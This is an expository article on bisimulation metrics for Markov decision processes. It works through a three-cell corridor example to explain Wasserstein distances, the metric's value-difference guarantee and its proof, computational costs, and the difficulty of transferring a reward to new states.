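# Bisimulation metrics, their guarantees about value, and the problem of transferring a reward with a distance built from it

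## Markov decision processes, state distances and the task of carrying values to new states

A bisimulation metric is a distance between the states of a Markov decision process. Two states are close when they earn similar rewards and every action leads from them to states that are also close. In *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012; first published in 2004) built such metrics for processes with finitely many states and proved that close states have similar optimal values. The value of one state can therefore be used to estimate the values of nearby states. It is harder to tell whether such a metric also justifies extending the reward to states where none has been defined, because the metric itself depends on the reward.

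### States, actions, rewards and values

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

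A policy π assigns an action to every state. The value of a state under π is the expected sum of rewards from there on, with each reward shrunk by a factor γ for every step it lies in the future:

V_π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting in s and following π.

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains that the discount factor γ keeps an infinite sum of rewards finite if the rewards are bounded, and favours early rewards over late ones. With γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step, so with γ = 0.9 it lasts about ten steps on average.

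The optimal value function V∗ gives, for each state, the highest value that any policy achieves from it. It satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

V∗(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V∗(s′) ], with the sum running over all next states s′.

In words, the value of a state is the largest sum of immediate reward and discounted future value that any action gives. For γ below 1 the equation has exactly one solution, and an agent behaves optimally if in each state it picks an action that attains the maximum. The usual way to find the solution is value iteration, which starts with a guess of zero for every state and repeatedly replaces the guess with the result of putting it into the right-hand side. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

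### A corridor of three cells

A corridor has three cells, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right. An agent can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into the wall at either end. It earns a reward of 1 for any action in cell 3 and nothing for actions in the other cells. The discount factor is 0.9.

The best plan is to go right and keep pushing against the right-hand wall. In cell 3 this gives V∗(3) = 1 + 0.9 V∗(3), so V∗(3) = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. In cell 2 the agent earns nothing and moves to cell 3, so V∗(2) = 0.9 × 10 = 9. Cell 1 is one step further away, so V∗(1) = 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Stepping left would yield only 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 from cell 3 and 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29 from cell 2.

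Value iteration approaches these numbers from below. Its estimates for the three cells are 0, 0 and 1 after the first sweep; 0, 0.9 and 1.9 after the second; and 0.81, 1.71 and 2.71 after the third. From the second sweep on, all three estimates are too low by 10 × 0.9ⁿ, where n is the number of sweeps. This error first drops below 0.01 after 66 sweeps.

Optimal values depend on whether the agent receives the reward once or repeatedly. Murphy describes a similar one-dimensional world with three ordinary cells, but there the agent receives a single reward of 1 on entering a goal, and the episode ends. At γ = 0.9 the optimal values are then 0.81, 0.9 and 1, a tenth of those in the corridor. At γ = 1 all three are 1, so the agent can no longer use them to choose a direction. The corridor's values at γ = 1 would be infinite, since its reward never stops.

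### Distances between states

A pseudometric d assigns each pair of states a nonnegative number such that d(s, s) = 0, d(s, t) = d(t, s), and d(s, u) ≤ d(s, t) + d(t, u). Unlike a metric in the strict sense, it can put different states at distance zero. The pairs at distance zero form its zero set, which is always an equivalence relation, so it sorts the states into groups whose members are at distance zero from each other. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces*, call a pseudometric a "semimetric" and then use "metric" loosely for convenience, as most of the literature does.

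The choice of distance matters a great deal, as two distances on the corridor show. One counts steps, d(i, j) = |i − j|. The other compares only immediate rewards, |r(i) − r(j)|, and puts cells 1 and 2 at distance zero, although their values are 8.1 and 9.

A function f of states is Lipschitz under a distance d, with constant K, if |f(s) − f(t)| ≤ K d(s, t) for every pair of states. This requires f to be equal at any two states at distance zero. The reward-only distance is zero between some states with different values, so V∗ is not Lipschitz under it for any K. V∗ is Lipschitz under the step-counting distance with K = 1, because the values differ by 0.9, 1 and 1.9 over distances of 1, 1 and 2, respectively.

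Such a constant lets us use the values of solved states to bound those of unsolved ones. Suppose we know that K = 1 and have computed only V∗(3) = 10. Cell 2 is one step away, so its value is between 9 and 11. If we also know that V∗(1) = 8.1, then V∗(2) must also lie between 7.1 and 9.1, which narrows the range to between 9 and 9.1. The true value is 9. More generally, Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro (2021), in *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning*, say that if we know what kind of continuity a function has under a metric, we can judge how well its value at one state extrapolates to others. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly count a Lipschitz value function among the marks of a good learned representation of states. However, the corridor calculation relies on knowing that K = 1, which we could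 check only by using the solved values, since the step count alone doesn't determine it.

Because actions can have uncertain results, comparing states also requires a distance between probability distributions. The Wasserstein distance, also called the Kantorovich distance, is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another, where moving from s to t covers a distance d(s, t). The problem goes back to a memoir of 1781 in which Gaspard Monge asked how to move a pile of sand into a ditch of equal volume with the least effort. Monge's version sends all the sand at one point to a single destination, which is not always possible. *Statistical Optimal Transport* (Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet, 2024) gives the example of a pile at 0 that must end up half at −1 and half at 1. Leonid Kantorovich's later version allows the sand at one point to be split.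 It minimizes the average distance over couplings, which are joint distributions whose marginals are the two given distributions.

Two states, x and y, are at distance 4. Distribution P puts 0.7 on x and 0.3 on y, and distribution Q puts 0.5 on each. The plan that turns P into Q with the smallest average distance moved leaves 0.5 at x and 0.3 at y and moves the remaining 0.2 from x to y. That average, 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, is the Wasserstein distance between P and Q. Pairing independent draws from P and Q gives a larger average of 0.5 × 4 = 2, because the two draws differ half the time.

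The Wasserstein distance between P and Q is also the largest possible difference between the averages of f under P and under Q, over all functions f that are Lipschitz under d with constant 1. Here the function with f(x) = 4 and f(y) = 0 attains this maximum, with averages of 2.8 and 2. The distance suits decision problems because the Bellman equation contains an average of V∗ over next states. If V∗ is Lipschitz with constant 1, replacing P with Q changes that average by at most the Wasserstein distance.

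If every distance between different states is set to 1, the Wasserstein distance becomes total variation, which is 0.2 in the example. Total variation is easier to compute, but it ignores how far apart the states are. As the paper on infinite state spaces points out, it puts two certain outcomes at distance 1 unless they are identical. Landing in cell 2 would therefore be as far from landing in cell 3 as landing in cell 1 is.

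### Exact bisimulation and its fragility

The oldest way to compare the behaviour of two states is to classify them as equivalent or not, without measuring how much they differ. Kemeny and Snell described when states of a Markov chain, a random process without actions, can be lumped together. Larsen and Skou developed the idea into probabilistic bisimulation to analyse computing processes. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, grouped equivalent states to replace an MDP with a smallest reduced MDP whose solution also solves the original.

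In an MDP with rewards, an equivalence relation on the states is a bisimulation if, under every action, any two related states earn equal rewards and have equal probability of moving into each equivalence class. Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation relates them. To find the classes of bisimilar states, an algorithm can start with all states in one class and split it wherever rewards differ. It then splits any class containing two states with different probabilities of reaching some other class, and repeats this until nothing changes. For a finite MDP this takes on the order of |A||S|³ operations, where |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states.

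In the corridor, the reward separates cell 3 from the other two, and then the action "right" separates cell 2, which leads to cell 3, from cell 1, which does not, so no cells merge. Suppose we add two starting cells, 1′ and 2′. From cell 2′, as from cell 2, right leads to cell 3 and left to cell 1. From cell 1′, right leads to cell 2′ and left runs into a wall. The procedure now ends with three classes, {1, 1′}, {2, 2′} and {3}, so the five-state problem reduces to the original corridor.

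Suppose next that the floor in 2′ is slightly slippery, so that moving right succeeds with probability 0.999 and otherwise the agent stays put. Cells 2 and 2′ now reach cell 3 with different probabilities, so they are no longer bisimilar. Cells 1 and 1′ are no longer bisimilar either, because cell 1 leads to 2 and cell 1′ leads to 2′, which are now in different classes. Changing one probability by 0.001 has increased the number of classes from three to five, one for each state. The optimal values have barely changed. Cell 2′ is worth about 8.9991 instead of 9, and cell 1′ about 8.0992 instead of 8.1.

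Ferns and colleagues make the same criticism using a four-state example in which two states reach a rewarding state with probabilities that depend on numbers p and q. The two are bisimilar only if p equals q exactly, even when the reward is barely above zero. This is a serious defect in practice because transition probabilities usually come from experiments or estimates, and one recorded slip in a thousand moves is enough to prevent two states from being merged. Merging states by looser measures of similarity is common, but Ferns, Castro and colleagues (2012) note in *Methods for Computing State Similarity in Markov Decision Processes* that many such approaches are heuristic.

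Giacalone and colleagues proposed replacing the yes-or-no relation with a pseudometric, and the bisimulation metric is the version for MDPs. But using a pseudometric does not by itself remove the sensitivity to small changes in probability. *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) shows this with coin tosses, using models that have labels on the states instead of rewards, and no actions. The distance between two states is the smallest probability, over all ways of running the two processes jointly, that they ever show different labels. If one person tosses a fair coin until it lands tails, and another does the same with a coin whose chance of tails is 0.5 + ε, the distance is ε/(0.5 + ε), which is 1/5 for ε = 1/8 and approaches zero as ε does. But if both keep tossing forever, the distance is 0 for two fair coins and jumps to 1 if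 the second coin has any bias at all, because small differences add up without limit over an endless run.

*On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) shows that the distance between bisimilar states stays small under all small enough errors in the probabilities exactly when the two processes can be run jointly so that, with probability 1, they eventually reach the same state. The coins tossed until tails meet this condition, since both processes end in one shared state, but the coins tossed forever do not. The paper also covers pairs that are not bisimilar, including one whose distance jumps from 0.05 to 1, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding which pairs are safe from such jumps.

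The jump occurs because these distances do not discount the future. If the endless tossers receive a reward of 1 for each head, with γ = 0.9, and both start from a head, their values differ by 9ε, or 0.09 for a bias of one percentage point. Discounted values give little weight to the distant future, where the two coins drift apart. The bisimulation metric for MDPs also discounts future differences, and Ferns and colleagues state that bisimilar states remain close under it after a slight perturbation.

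### Extrapolating values and transferring a reward

Carrying values from familiar states to new ones can mean either of two tasks. One is extrapolating values, where the reward is known everywhere but the state space is too large to solve. One therefore solves part of it, or a coarser version, and uses a distance to estimate the rest. For this task, Ferns and colleagues suggest clustering all states within a small distance of a chosen seed state, or using the distance to pick the prototypes for a nearest-neighbour estimate. Computing the distance from the reward is unobjectionable here, since the reward is given. The estimates can also be right or wrong, because the Bellman equation fixes the value of every unsolved state whether or not anyone has computed it.

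Transferring a reward means extending a reward defined only on a source space to a target space. This is necessary when an agent replaces its model of the world, a situation that de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called an ontological crisis. It is also necessary within a single model if its designer has assigned rewards to only some states. The Bellman equation cannot be written for the target states until the reward is extended, because r(s, a) is undefined there.

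Suppose the agent discovers that the corridor has four cells, not three. Its old reward was for standing in cell 3, which was also the last cell. If the reward belongs to the last cell, the optimal values in the new corridor are 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10. If it belongs to the third cell, the agent can no longer earn it at every step, because cell 3 no longer has a wall to push against. The agent has to step out and come back, so the values are about 4.26, 4.74, 5.26 and 4.74. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases, so the agent cannot work out which reward is right by further computation on the four-cell model.

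Copying the old values instead of the reward still requires choosing where to place the reward. The values 8.1, 9 and 10 depended on the old corridor's length and the position of its wall, and neither placement of the reward reproduces them in the first three cells.

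## Computing a bisimulation distance

The distance between two states depends on the distances between the states that follow them, so a bisimulation metric has to be defined by an equation that refers to itself. Ferns and colleagues write this equation with an operator F, which takes any candidate distance d and returns a revised one:

F(d)(s, t) = maxₐ [ |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + c · W_d( P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a) ) ]

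The first term is the reward gap under action a. In the second, W_d is the Wasserstein distance between the two next-state distributions, with d as the distance between individual states. The transition weight c, which lies between 0 and 1, discounts a difference once for each step it lies in the future. The maximum is over all actions, so the action under which the two states differ most determines their distance. The bisimulation metric is the distance d that F leaves unchanged, so d = F(d).

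### The corridor's distances

Every move in the three-cell corridor has a certain result. Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, proves that W_d is then simply the distance d between the two next states. With c = 0.9, the equation d = F(d) becomes:

d(3, 2) = 1 + 0.9 · max[ d(2, 1), d(3, 3) ]

d(2, 1) = 0 + 0.9 · max[ d(1, 1), d(3, 2) ]

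d(3, 1) = 1 + 0.9 · max[ d(2, 1), d(3, 2) ]

In each maximum, the first entry is for the action "left" and the second is for "right". Since d(3, 3) and d(1, 1) are zero, the first two lines give d(3, 2) = 1 + 0.81 d(3, 2), so d(3, 2) = 1/0.19 = 5.26. Then d(2, 1) = 0.9 × 5.26 = 4.74, and the third line gives d(3, 1) = 1 + 4.74 = 5.74.

The distance of 5.26 comes from comparing two agents that start in cells 3 and 2 and must always take the same action. Going left puts them in cells 2 and 1, where neither earns a reward, and going right returns them to cells 3 and 2. If they alternate, their rewards differ by 1 on every second step, and the discounted total is 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 5.26. An agent maximising its reward would not keep leaving cell 3. The metric counts this behaviour anyway, which Castro calls its pessimism, so the distance is much larger than the difference of 1 between the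 two optimal values.

In the slippery version of the corridor, a move right from cell 2′ fails with probability 0.001, so we have to compute a nontrivial Wasserstein distance. The optimal transport plan moves 0.001 of the probability between cells 3 and 2′, which are 5.26 apart. This gives d(2, 2′) = 0.9 × 0.001 × 5.26 = 0.0047 and, one step further back, d(1, 1′) = 0.9 × 0.0047 = 0.0043.

### Why iteration converges, and how fast

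If two candidate distances, h and h′, differ by at most ε on every pair of states, then the average distance that any given plan moves probability differs by at most ε between them. The two Wasserstein distances therefore also differ by at most ε. F multiplies them by c and adds the same reward gap to both. Taking the largest result over the actions cannot increase the difference, so F(h) and F(h′) differ by at most cε.

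A contraction is a map that shrinks every difference by a fixed factor below 1. It cannot have two fixed points, because the map would have to bring them closer together while leaving both in place. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a fixed point exists, and applying F repeatedly approaches it from any starting distance.

The computation usually starts with a distance of zero between all states. In the corridor, the estimates of d(3, 2), d(2, 1) and d(3, 1) are 1, 0 and 1 after the first round; 1, 0.9 and 1.9 after the second; and 1.81, 0.9 and 1.9 after the third. From this start the estimates never fall, so they are too low until they converge. Anyone who stops early and needs an upper bound must add the remaining error. The rounds also separate states in the same order as the partition-splitting algorithm for exact bisimulation. Ferns and colleagues prove this in general in their paper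 on infinite state spaces.

If all distances start at zero, the error after n rounds is at most cⁿR/(1 − c), where R is the largest reward gap. With c = 0.9 and R = 1, this guarantees an error below 0.01 after 66 rounds, the same number as for value iteration. In the corridor, 60 rounds are enough. With c = 0.99, the bound guarantees this error after 917 rounds.

### The 2004 and 2005 forms

The operator above is the 2005 form. In the original 2004 paper, Ferns and colleagues gave the reward gap a weight of its own:

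F(d)(s, t) = maxₐ [ c_R |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + c_T · W_d( P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a) ) ], with c_R + c_T ≤ 1.

They also rescaled rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so no distance exceeds 1. They suggested the weights c_T = γ and c_R = 1 − γ. If c_T = c and the rewards are the same, the 2004 distance is c_R times the 2005 distance, because multiplying every distance between states by a constant multiplies the Wasserstein distance by the same constant. With c_R = 0.1, the corridor's distances become 0.526, 0.474 and 0.574.

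The number of rounds needed depends on the scale of the distance. For an accuracy of δ, the 2004 paper prescribes ln δ / ln c_T rounds, rounded up, which is 44 for δ = 0.01 and c_T = 0.9. Castro repeats this formula for the operator without c_R, where it gives too few rounds. After 44 rounds, the corridor's unscaled distances are still off by as much as 0.05.

The 2005 paper by Ferns and colleagues extends the metric to infinitely many states, assuming that rewards are bounded and that both the reward and the next-state distribution vary continuously with the state. In one example that can be solved by hand, the states are the numbers from 0 to 1. Action a earns 1 − s and moves the agent to a random point, while action b earns s and leaves it where it is. Under a, two states x and y have the same next-state distribution, so they differ only by the reward gap |x − y|. Under b, the same gap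 recurs at every step because the agent stays put. Taking the larger of the two gives d(x, y) = |x − y| + c · d(x, y), so d(x, y) = |x − y|/(1 − c). The paper offers no satisfactory general method for computing the metric on continuous spaces.

It does bound how much the metric can change when the model changes. If the rewards stay the same, each distance changes by at most 2Rc/(1 − c)² times the largest total-variation change in any next-state distribution. The bound is very loose for the slip of 0.001 in the corridor, where it allows a change of 0.18 and the largest actual change is 0.0047.

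### The cost on a finite process

If transitions are random, each round requires solving a transport problem for every pair of states and every action. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, Kastner and colleagues, 2023) points out that this search for an optimal coupling makes the metric computationally demanding even when all the states can be listed. With 100 states and four actions, each round involves 19,800 transport problems, or about 1.3 million over 66 rounds.

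In 2004, Ferns and colleagues calculated that a round takes on the order of |A||S|⁴ log |S| operations, with |S|² log |S| for each transport problem. In their later paper on computing state similarity, they give a worst case of |S|³ log |S| for each problem, which would raise the total for a round to |A||S|⁵ log |S|. Deterministic processes avoid most of this computation, because each transport problem reduces to looking up one distance.

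In the later paper's tests at γ = 0.9, computing the exact metric took 41 seconds on a grid world with 36 states and 1,024 seconds on a 64-state problem in which a robot fetches coffee. The program did not finish on a grid with 100 states. Starting each transport problem from the previous round's solution cut the 41 seconds to 15 but more than doubled the memory used, and this method completed only the smallest problem. The paper favors estimating the distributions from samples. Computers are much faster now, but running time grows with the fourth or fifth power of the number of states, so the extra speed allows only modestly larger problems.

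A different algorithm can reduce the number of rounds. Panangaden (2023), in *FOPPS Lectures*, notes a result by Ferns and Precup that the bisimulation metric is the value function of a suitably constructed MDP. Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, extends this idea to robust MDPs, in which the transition probabilities are known only to lie in some set and the agent plans for the worst case. In the robust MDP for the metric, each state is a pair of original states. The agent chooses actions to make the total reward gap large, and an opponent chooses couplings to keep it small.

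This lets Pérez replace the rounds with policy iteration, which computes the full value of one plan, improves the plan, and repeats until it can't be improved further. Policy iteration runs in polynomial time for a fixed discount factor, and it was more efficient than the standard iteration in the paper's experiments.

### The total-variation shortcut

A much cheaper variant applies F only once. It starts from a distance that puts every two different states as far apart as possible, at R/(1 − c). The Wasserstein distance is then a multiple of total variation, which is a simple sum, and the result is

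d_TV(s, t) = maxₐ [ |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + (cR/(1 − c)) · TV( P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a) ) ].

This distance is never smaller than the true metric. Ferns and colleagues found total variation 100 to 10,000 times faster to compute, but it behaved badly at high discount factors. They merged the cells of a 5 × 5 grid that lay within a tolerance ε of a chosen cell, and gradually raised ε. At γ = 0.9, the total-variation version jumped from merging nothing to merging all the states into one.

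The corridor shows why. The table multiplies all distances by 1 − c, so that the largest possible distance is 1.

| Cells | Metric, c = 0.1 | Total variation, c = 0.1 | Metric, c = 0.9 | Total variation, c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| 3 and 2 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 |

For any two cells, some action leads to different next cells, and total variation treats all different cells as equally far apart. This hardly matters at c = 0.1, because the reward gap has most of the weight. At c = 0.9 the transitions have most of the weight, so the distance between any two cells is between 0.9 and 1, which means that a tolerance below 0.9 merges no cells and a tolerance of 1 merges all of them.

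Total variation can assign a positive distance even to bisimilar states. In the five-cell corridor without the slip, cells 1 and 1′ are bisimilar, but "right" leads from 1 to 2 and from 1′ to 2′, so d_TV(1, 1′) = 9 on the original scale. A second variant first computes the exact bisimulation classes, then compares only the probabilities of reaching each class, which gives cells 1 and 1′ a distance of 0. But once cell 2′ becomes slippery, cells 2 and 2′ fall into different classes, and the distance between 1 and 1′ jumps to 9. Ferns and colleagues note this discontinuity. In their tests, plain total variation took 42 seconds on a 196-state grid that the exact method could not handle, but merging states by it gave very poor estimates of value.

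### The metric as an optimal transport problem

If a fixed policy chooses the actions, an MDP becomes a Markov chain, and the maximum over actions disappears. Calo, Jonsson and colleagues (2024), in *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently*, study this case. They start with a ground cost g(x, y) for being in state x of one chain and state y of another at the same time. They run the two chains jointly, add up the discounted ground costs, and look for the joint process with the smallest expected total. Neither chain may depend on the other's future. The smallest total U satisfies

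U(x, y) = g(x, y) + γ · W_U( P(· | x), P(· | y) ).

Setting g(x, y) = (1 − γ)|r(x) − r(y)| gives the bisimulation metric for chains, on the 2004 scale. The construction and its convergence argument also work for any other bounded ground cost.

The choice of ground cost can change which states count as close. Suppose the agent in the corridor always goes right, and γ = 0.9. If the ground cost is the unscaled reward gap, cells 3 and 2 are at distance 1 and cells 2 and 1 at distance 0.9. If it is 0 for identical cells and 1 for different ones, the distances are 1 and 1.9, so cell 2 is now closer to cell 3 than to cell 1. *Differentiating Bisimulation Metrics* (Calo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this 0-or-1 cost to imitate an expert on a five-state chain whose reward is unknown, and describes the ground cost as a modelling assumption that depends on the application. *Optimal Transport Meets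 Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about optimal transport in general, where the cost might be path length for navigation or a distance between learned features for images.

The two chains may also have different state spaces. The 2024 paper compares a nine-cell grid with a building of four rooms, each a rotated copy of that grid, and the distances reproduce the building's symmetries. Both state spaces need a reward if the ground cost is the reward gap.

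Calo and colleagues also turn the problem into a linear program, with |X|²|Y|² variables for chains of |X| and |Y| states, and solve it approximately with an algorithm called Sinkhorn Value Iteration. Their guarantee is weak. For two three-state chains at γ = 0.9, with costs of at most 1, it ensures an accuracy of 0.1 only after about seven billion iterations, and it assumes the algorithm solves an inner set of equations exactly each time. In their experiments, though, the estimates converged to the true distance even with a single inner update per iteration.

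The 2026 paper derives the gradient of the distance with respect to a chain's parameters, so one can fit a model by gradually reducing its distance to a target. In one test, with the reward gap as ground cost, the method compressed 25 states into 5 and recovered the five groups of identical states built into the test. Memory use still grows as |X|²|Y|², which limits the current version to chains of a few hundred states.

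### The distance without a reward

Bisimulation does not always need a reward. In the labelled processes that Panangaden also covers, some actions are impossible in some states, and two states differ if one allows an action that the other does not. An MDP in which every action is always available has no such differences, so only a reward gap can make a distance positive. Without the reward, the corridor's equations become d(3, 2) = 0.9 d(2, 1) and d(2, 1) = 0.9 d(3, 2). Their only solution is zero for both distances, even though cell 3 is next to a wall and cell 2 is not.

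If all reward gaps in an MDP are zero, all distances between its states are zero. Let M be the largest of these distances. Each distance is c times an average of distances that are at most M, so M ≤ cM. Since c < 1, M = 0.

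## Deriving the value guarantee and checking its conditions

Optimal values are discounted sums of rewards, and the bisimulation metric is a discounted sum of reward gaps, so the metric should limit how far apart two values can be. Ferns and colleagues prove that it does. If the transition weight c is at least as large as the discount factor γ, then

|V∗(s) − V∗(t)| ≤ d(s, t) for every pair of states s and t.

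In other words, V∗ is Lipschitz under d with constant 1. The theorem gives us this constant before we solve for V∗, whereas for the step-counting distance on the corridor we could find the constant only by looking at the solved values.

### The proof by induction

The proof runs value iteration and the distance iteration side by side, both starting from zero. Let V_n and d_n be the results after n rounds. We show by induction that |V_n(s) − V_n(t)| ≤ d_n(s, t) for every n. This holds at n = 0 because both sides are zero. Suppose it holds at n.

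V_{n+1}(s) and V_{n+1}(t) are both maxima over the same set of actions. If action a is best in s, then t is worth at least what a yields there, so the two maxima differ by no more than the largest difference under any single action:

|V_{n+1}(s) − V_{n+1}(t)| ≤ maxₐ | r(s, a) − r(t, a) + γ Σ [P(u | s, a) − P(u | t, a)] V_n(u) |, with the sum running over all next states u.

We now split off the reward gap and write γV_n as c times (γ/c)V_n:

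… ≤ maxₐ [ |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + c · | Σ [P(u | s, a) − P(u | t, a)] (γ/c)V_n(u) | ].

The remaining sum is the difference between the averages of (γ/c)V_n under the two next-state distributions. The Wasserstein distance is the largest such difference over all functions with Lipschitz constant at most 1, which are the feasible solutions of the dual transport problem. By assumption, V_n has Lipschitz constant at most 1 under d_n. If c ≥ γ, the same is true of (γ/c)V_n, so it is feasible and the sum is at most the Wasserstein distance under d_n. Only this step requires c ≥ γ. The right-hand side is then at most F(d_n)(s, t), which is d_{n+1}(s, t), and letting n go to infinity gives the theorem.

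In the corridor, the two iterations agree exactly at first. After two rounds, the value gap and the distance are both 1 between cells 3 and 2, 0.9 between cells 2 and 1, and 1.9 between cells 3 and 1. In the third round, the value gaps don't change, but d(3, 2) rises to 1.81 because the metric now includes the detour to the left. The distances keep growing in later rounds, while the value gaps don't.

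The proof uses the Wasserstein distance only as an upper bound, so any larger quantity also works. The total-variation variants therefore have the same guarantee. More generally, Ferns and colleagues show that the metric is the smallest distance d with F(d) ≤ d. To certify that a candidate distance bounds differences in V∗, one can apply F to it once and check that no entry increases. Distances smaller than the metric may not bound these differences. For example, after one application of F to the zero distance, d(2, 1) is still 0, although the optimal values of the two cells differ by 0.9.

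The same argument also bounds differences in action values. Q∗(s, a) is the value of taking action a in s and acting optimally afterwards. *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* states that |Q∗(s, a) − Q∗(t, a)| ≤ d(s, t) for every action, including bad ones. In the corridor, stepping left is worth 9.1 in cell 3 and 7.29 in cell 2, a difference of 1.81, while the optimal values of the two cells differ by only 1. Part of the apparent slack in the metric therefore exists because the bound also covers actions that an optimal agent never takes.

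Castro proved the corresponding bound for a fixed policy π, with V_π in place of V∗ and the on-policy metric in place of d. If the agent in the corridor always goes right, the on-policy distances equal the value gaps exactly. But always going right is the optimal policy, so getting this result requires already knowing the optimal policy.

### The finite and the continuous version

The 2004 theorem states that c_R |V∗(s) − V∗(t)| ≤ d(s, t), with rewards between 0 and 1, c_R + c_T ≤ 1 and γ ≤ c_T. The distance therefore bounds the difference in values only after division by c_R, which is easy to forget. With c_R = 0.1, for example, the distance between cells 2 and 1 is 0.474 but their values differ by 0.9, and dividing the distance by 0.1 gives a valid bound of 4.74. If the original rewards were rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the result must also be multiplied by their original range.

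In this version the transport dual also requires feasible functions to stay between 0 and 1, so the proof must also show that its function, now c_R(γ/c_T)V_n, stays in this range. Since V_n is at most 1/(1 − γ) and c_R is at most 1 − c_T, the function is at most (γ/c_T) · (1 − c_T)/(1 − γ), and both factors are at most 1 when γ ≤ c_T. The theorem as printed requires γ < c_T, which would exclude the paper's own recommended choice of c_T = γ, but the proof also works when the two are equal.

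When there are infinitely many states, Ferns and colleagues assume that rewards are bounded and continuous and that next-state distributions are continuous. The distributions need only be weakly continuous, meaning that as a sequence of states approaches s, the average of any bounded continuous function over their next states approaches its average over the next states of s. Under these assumptions, every V_n is continuous. Without them, V∗ might not be measurable, and the average in the Bellman equation would then be undefined. The assumptions hold automatically in a finite MDP.

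The assumption that the reward is continuous is the most likely to fail, since a task with a goal often gives a reward of 1 inside some region and 0 just outside it. The paper calls the assumption "non-standard, but very mild" and suggests replacing each jump with a steep smooth curve. That seems fair for planning, although the guarantee then applies to the smoothed reward.

In the paper's example on the numbers from 0 to 1, the distance between x and y is 10|x − y| when c = γ = 0.9. Solving the Bellman equation shows that the agent should stay put and earn s if s is above about 0.76, and otherwise take the action that earns 1 − s and moves it to a random point. The paper puts this switch at 0.5, but its formula for V∗ does not satisfy the Bellman equation. Above the switch, V∗(s) = 10s, so the difference in value between two states equals their distance and the bound is tight. Below the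 switch, V∗(s) is about 8.36 − s, so the distance between two states is ten times their difference in value.

### When the transition weight is below the discount factor

If c is smaller than γ, the factor γ/c exceeds 1, so (γ/c)V_n may no longer be feasible and the induction fails. The conclusion can also fail. With γ = 0.9 and c = 0.1, the corridor's cells 2 and 1 are at distance 0.10, but their values differ by 0.9, because the reward that separates them is one step away and the metric discounts it by 0.1 instead of the value function's 0.9.

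Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, repair the bound for a fixed policy by adding a correction. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a reward weight of 1,

|V_π(s) − V_π(t)| ≤ d_π(s, t) + 2(γ − c) / ((1 − γ)(1 − c)), if c < γ.

The proof treats d_π as the metric of a second MDP, identical except that its discount factor is c, so the ordinary theorem applies to it unchanged. Switching the discount factor back from c to γ changes the value of any state by at most (γ − c)/((1 − γ)(1 − c)), and the correction counts this amount twice, once for s and once for t. The argument extends to V∗ because the optimal values under the two discount factors differ by at most the same amount.

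The correction is usually too large to be useful. With γ = 0.9 and c = 0.1 it is 17.8, although no two values can differ by more than 10. It drops below that ceiling only if c is above 2γ − 1, which is 0.8 for γ = 0.9 and 0.98 for γ = 0.99. The correction can be halved if rewards are nonnegative, because a larger discount factor can then only raise values, so the gap between two states changes by at most the larger of the two increases. Even with the halved correction, the corridor's bound at c = 0.1 is 8.99, while the true gap is 0.9.

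Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong nevertheless got surprisingly strong results with c below γ in their experiments with learned distances. The theorem doesn't explain these results, and the two researchers speculate that the learned features may contain information about both timescales.

The value guarantee still holds when c is above γ, but the bound is looser. Raising c to 0.99 increases the unscaled distance between cells 3 and 2 from 5.26 to 50.25, while the values stay the same. If the purpose is the value guarantee, c = γ is the best choice.

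### Starting from a distance that is already given

A different family of results looks similar and is easy to confuse with this theorem. It starts from a distance ρ that someone has already chosen, such as the number of steps or the length of a straight line, and assumes that rewards and transitions are Lipschitz under it. For every action, the reward gap between s and t must be at most L_R · ρ(s, t), and the Wasserstein distance between their next-state distributions at most L_P · ρ(s, t). *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* credits Gelada and colleagues with the result that if γL_P < 1, then Q∗ is Lipschitz under ρ with constant

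K = L_R / (1 − γL_P).

V∗ is then Lipschitz with the same constant. The condition γL_P < 1 has no counterpart in the bisimulation theorem. L_P measures how much one step can stretch the distance between two states, and the condition requires discounting to more than offset that stretching.

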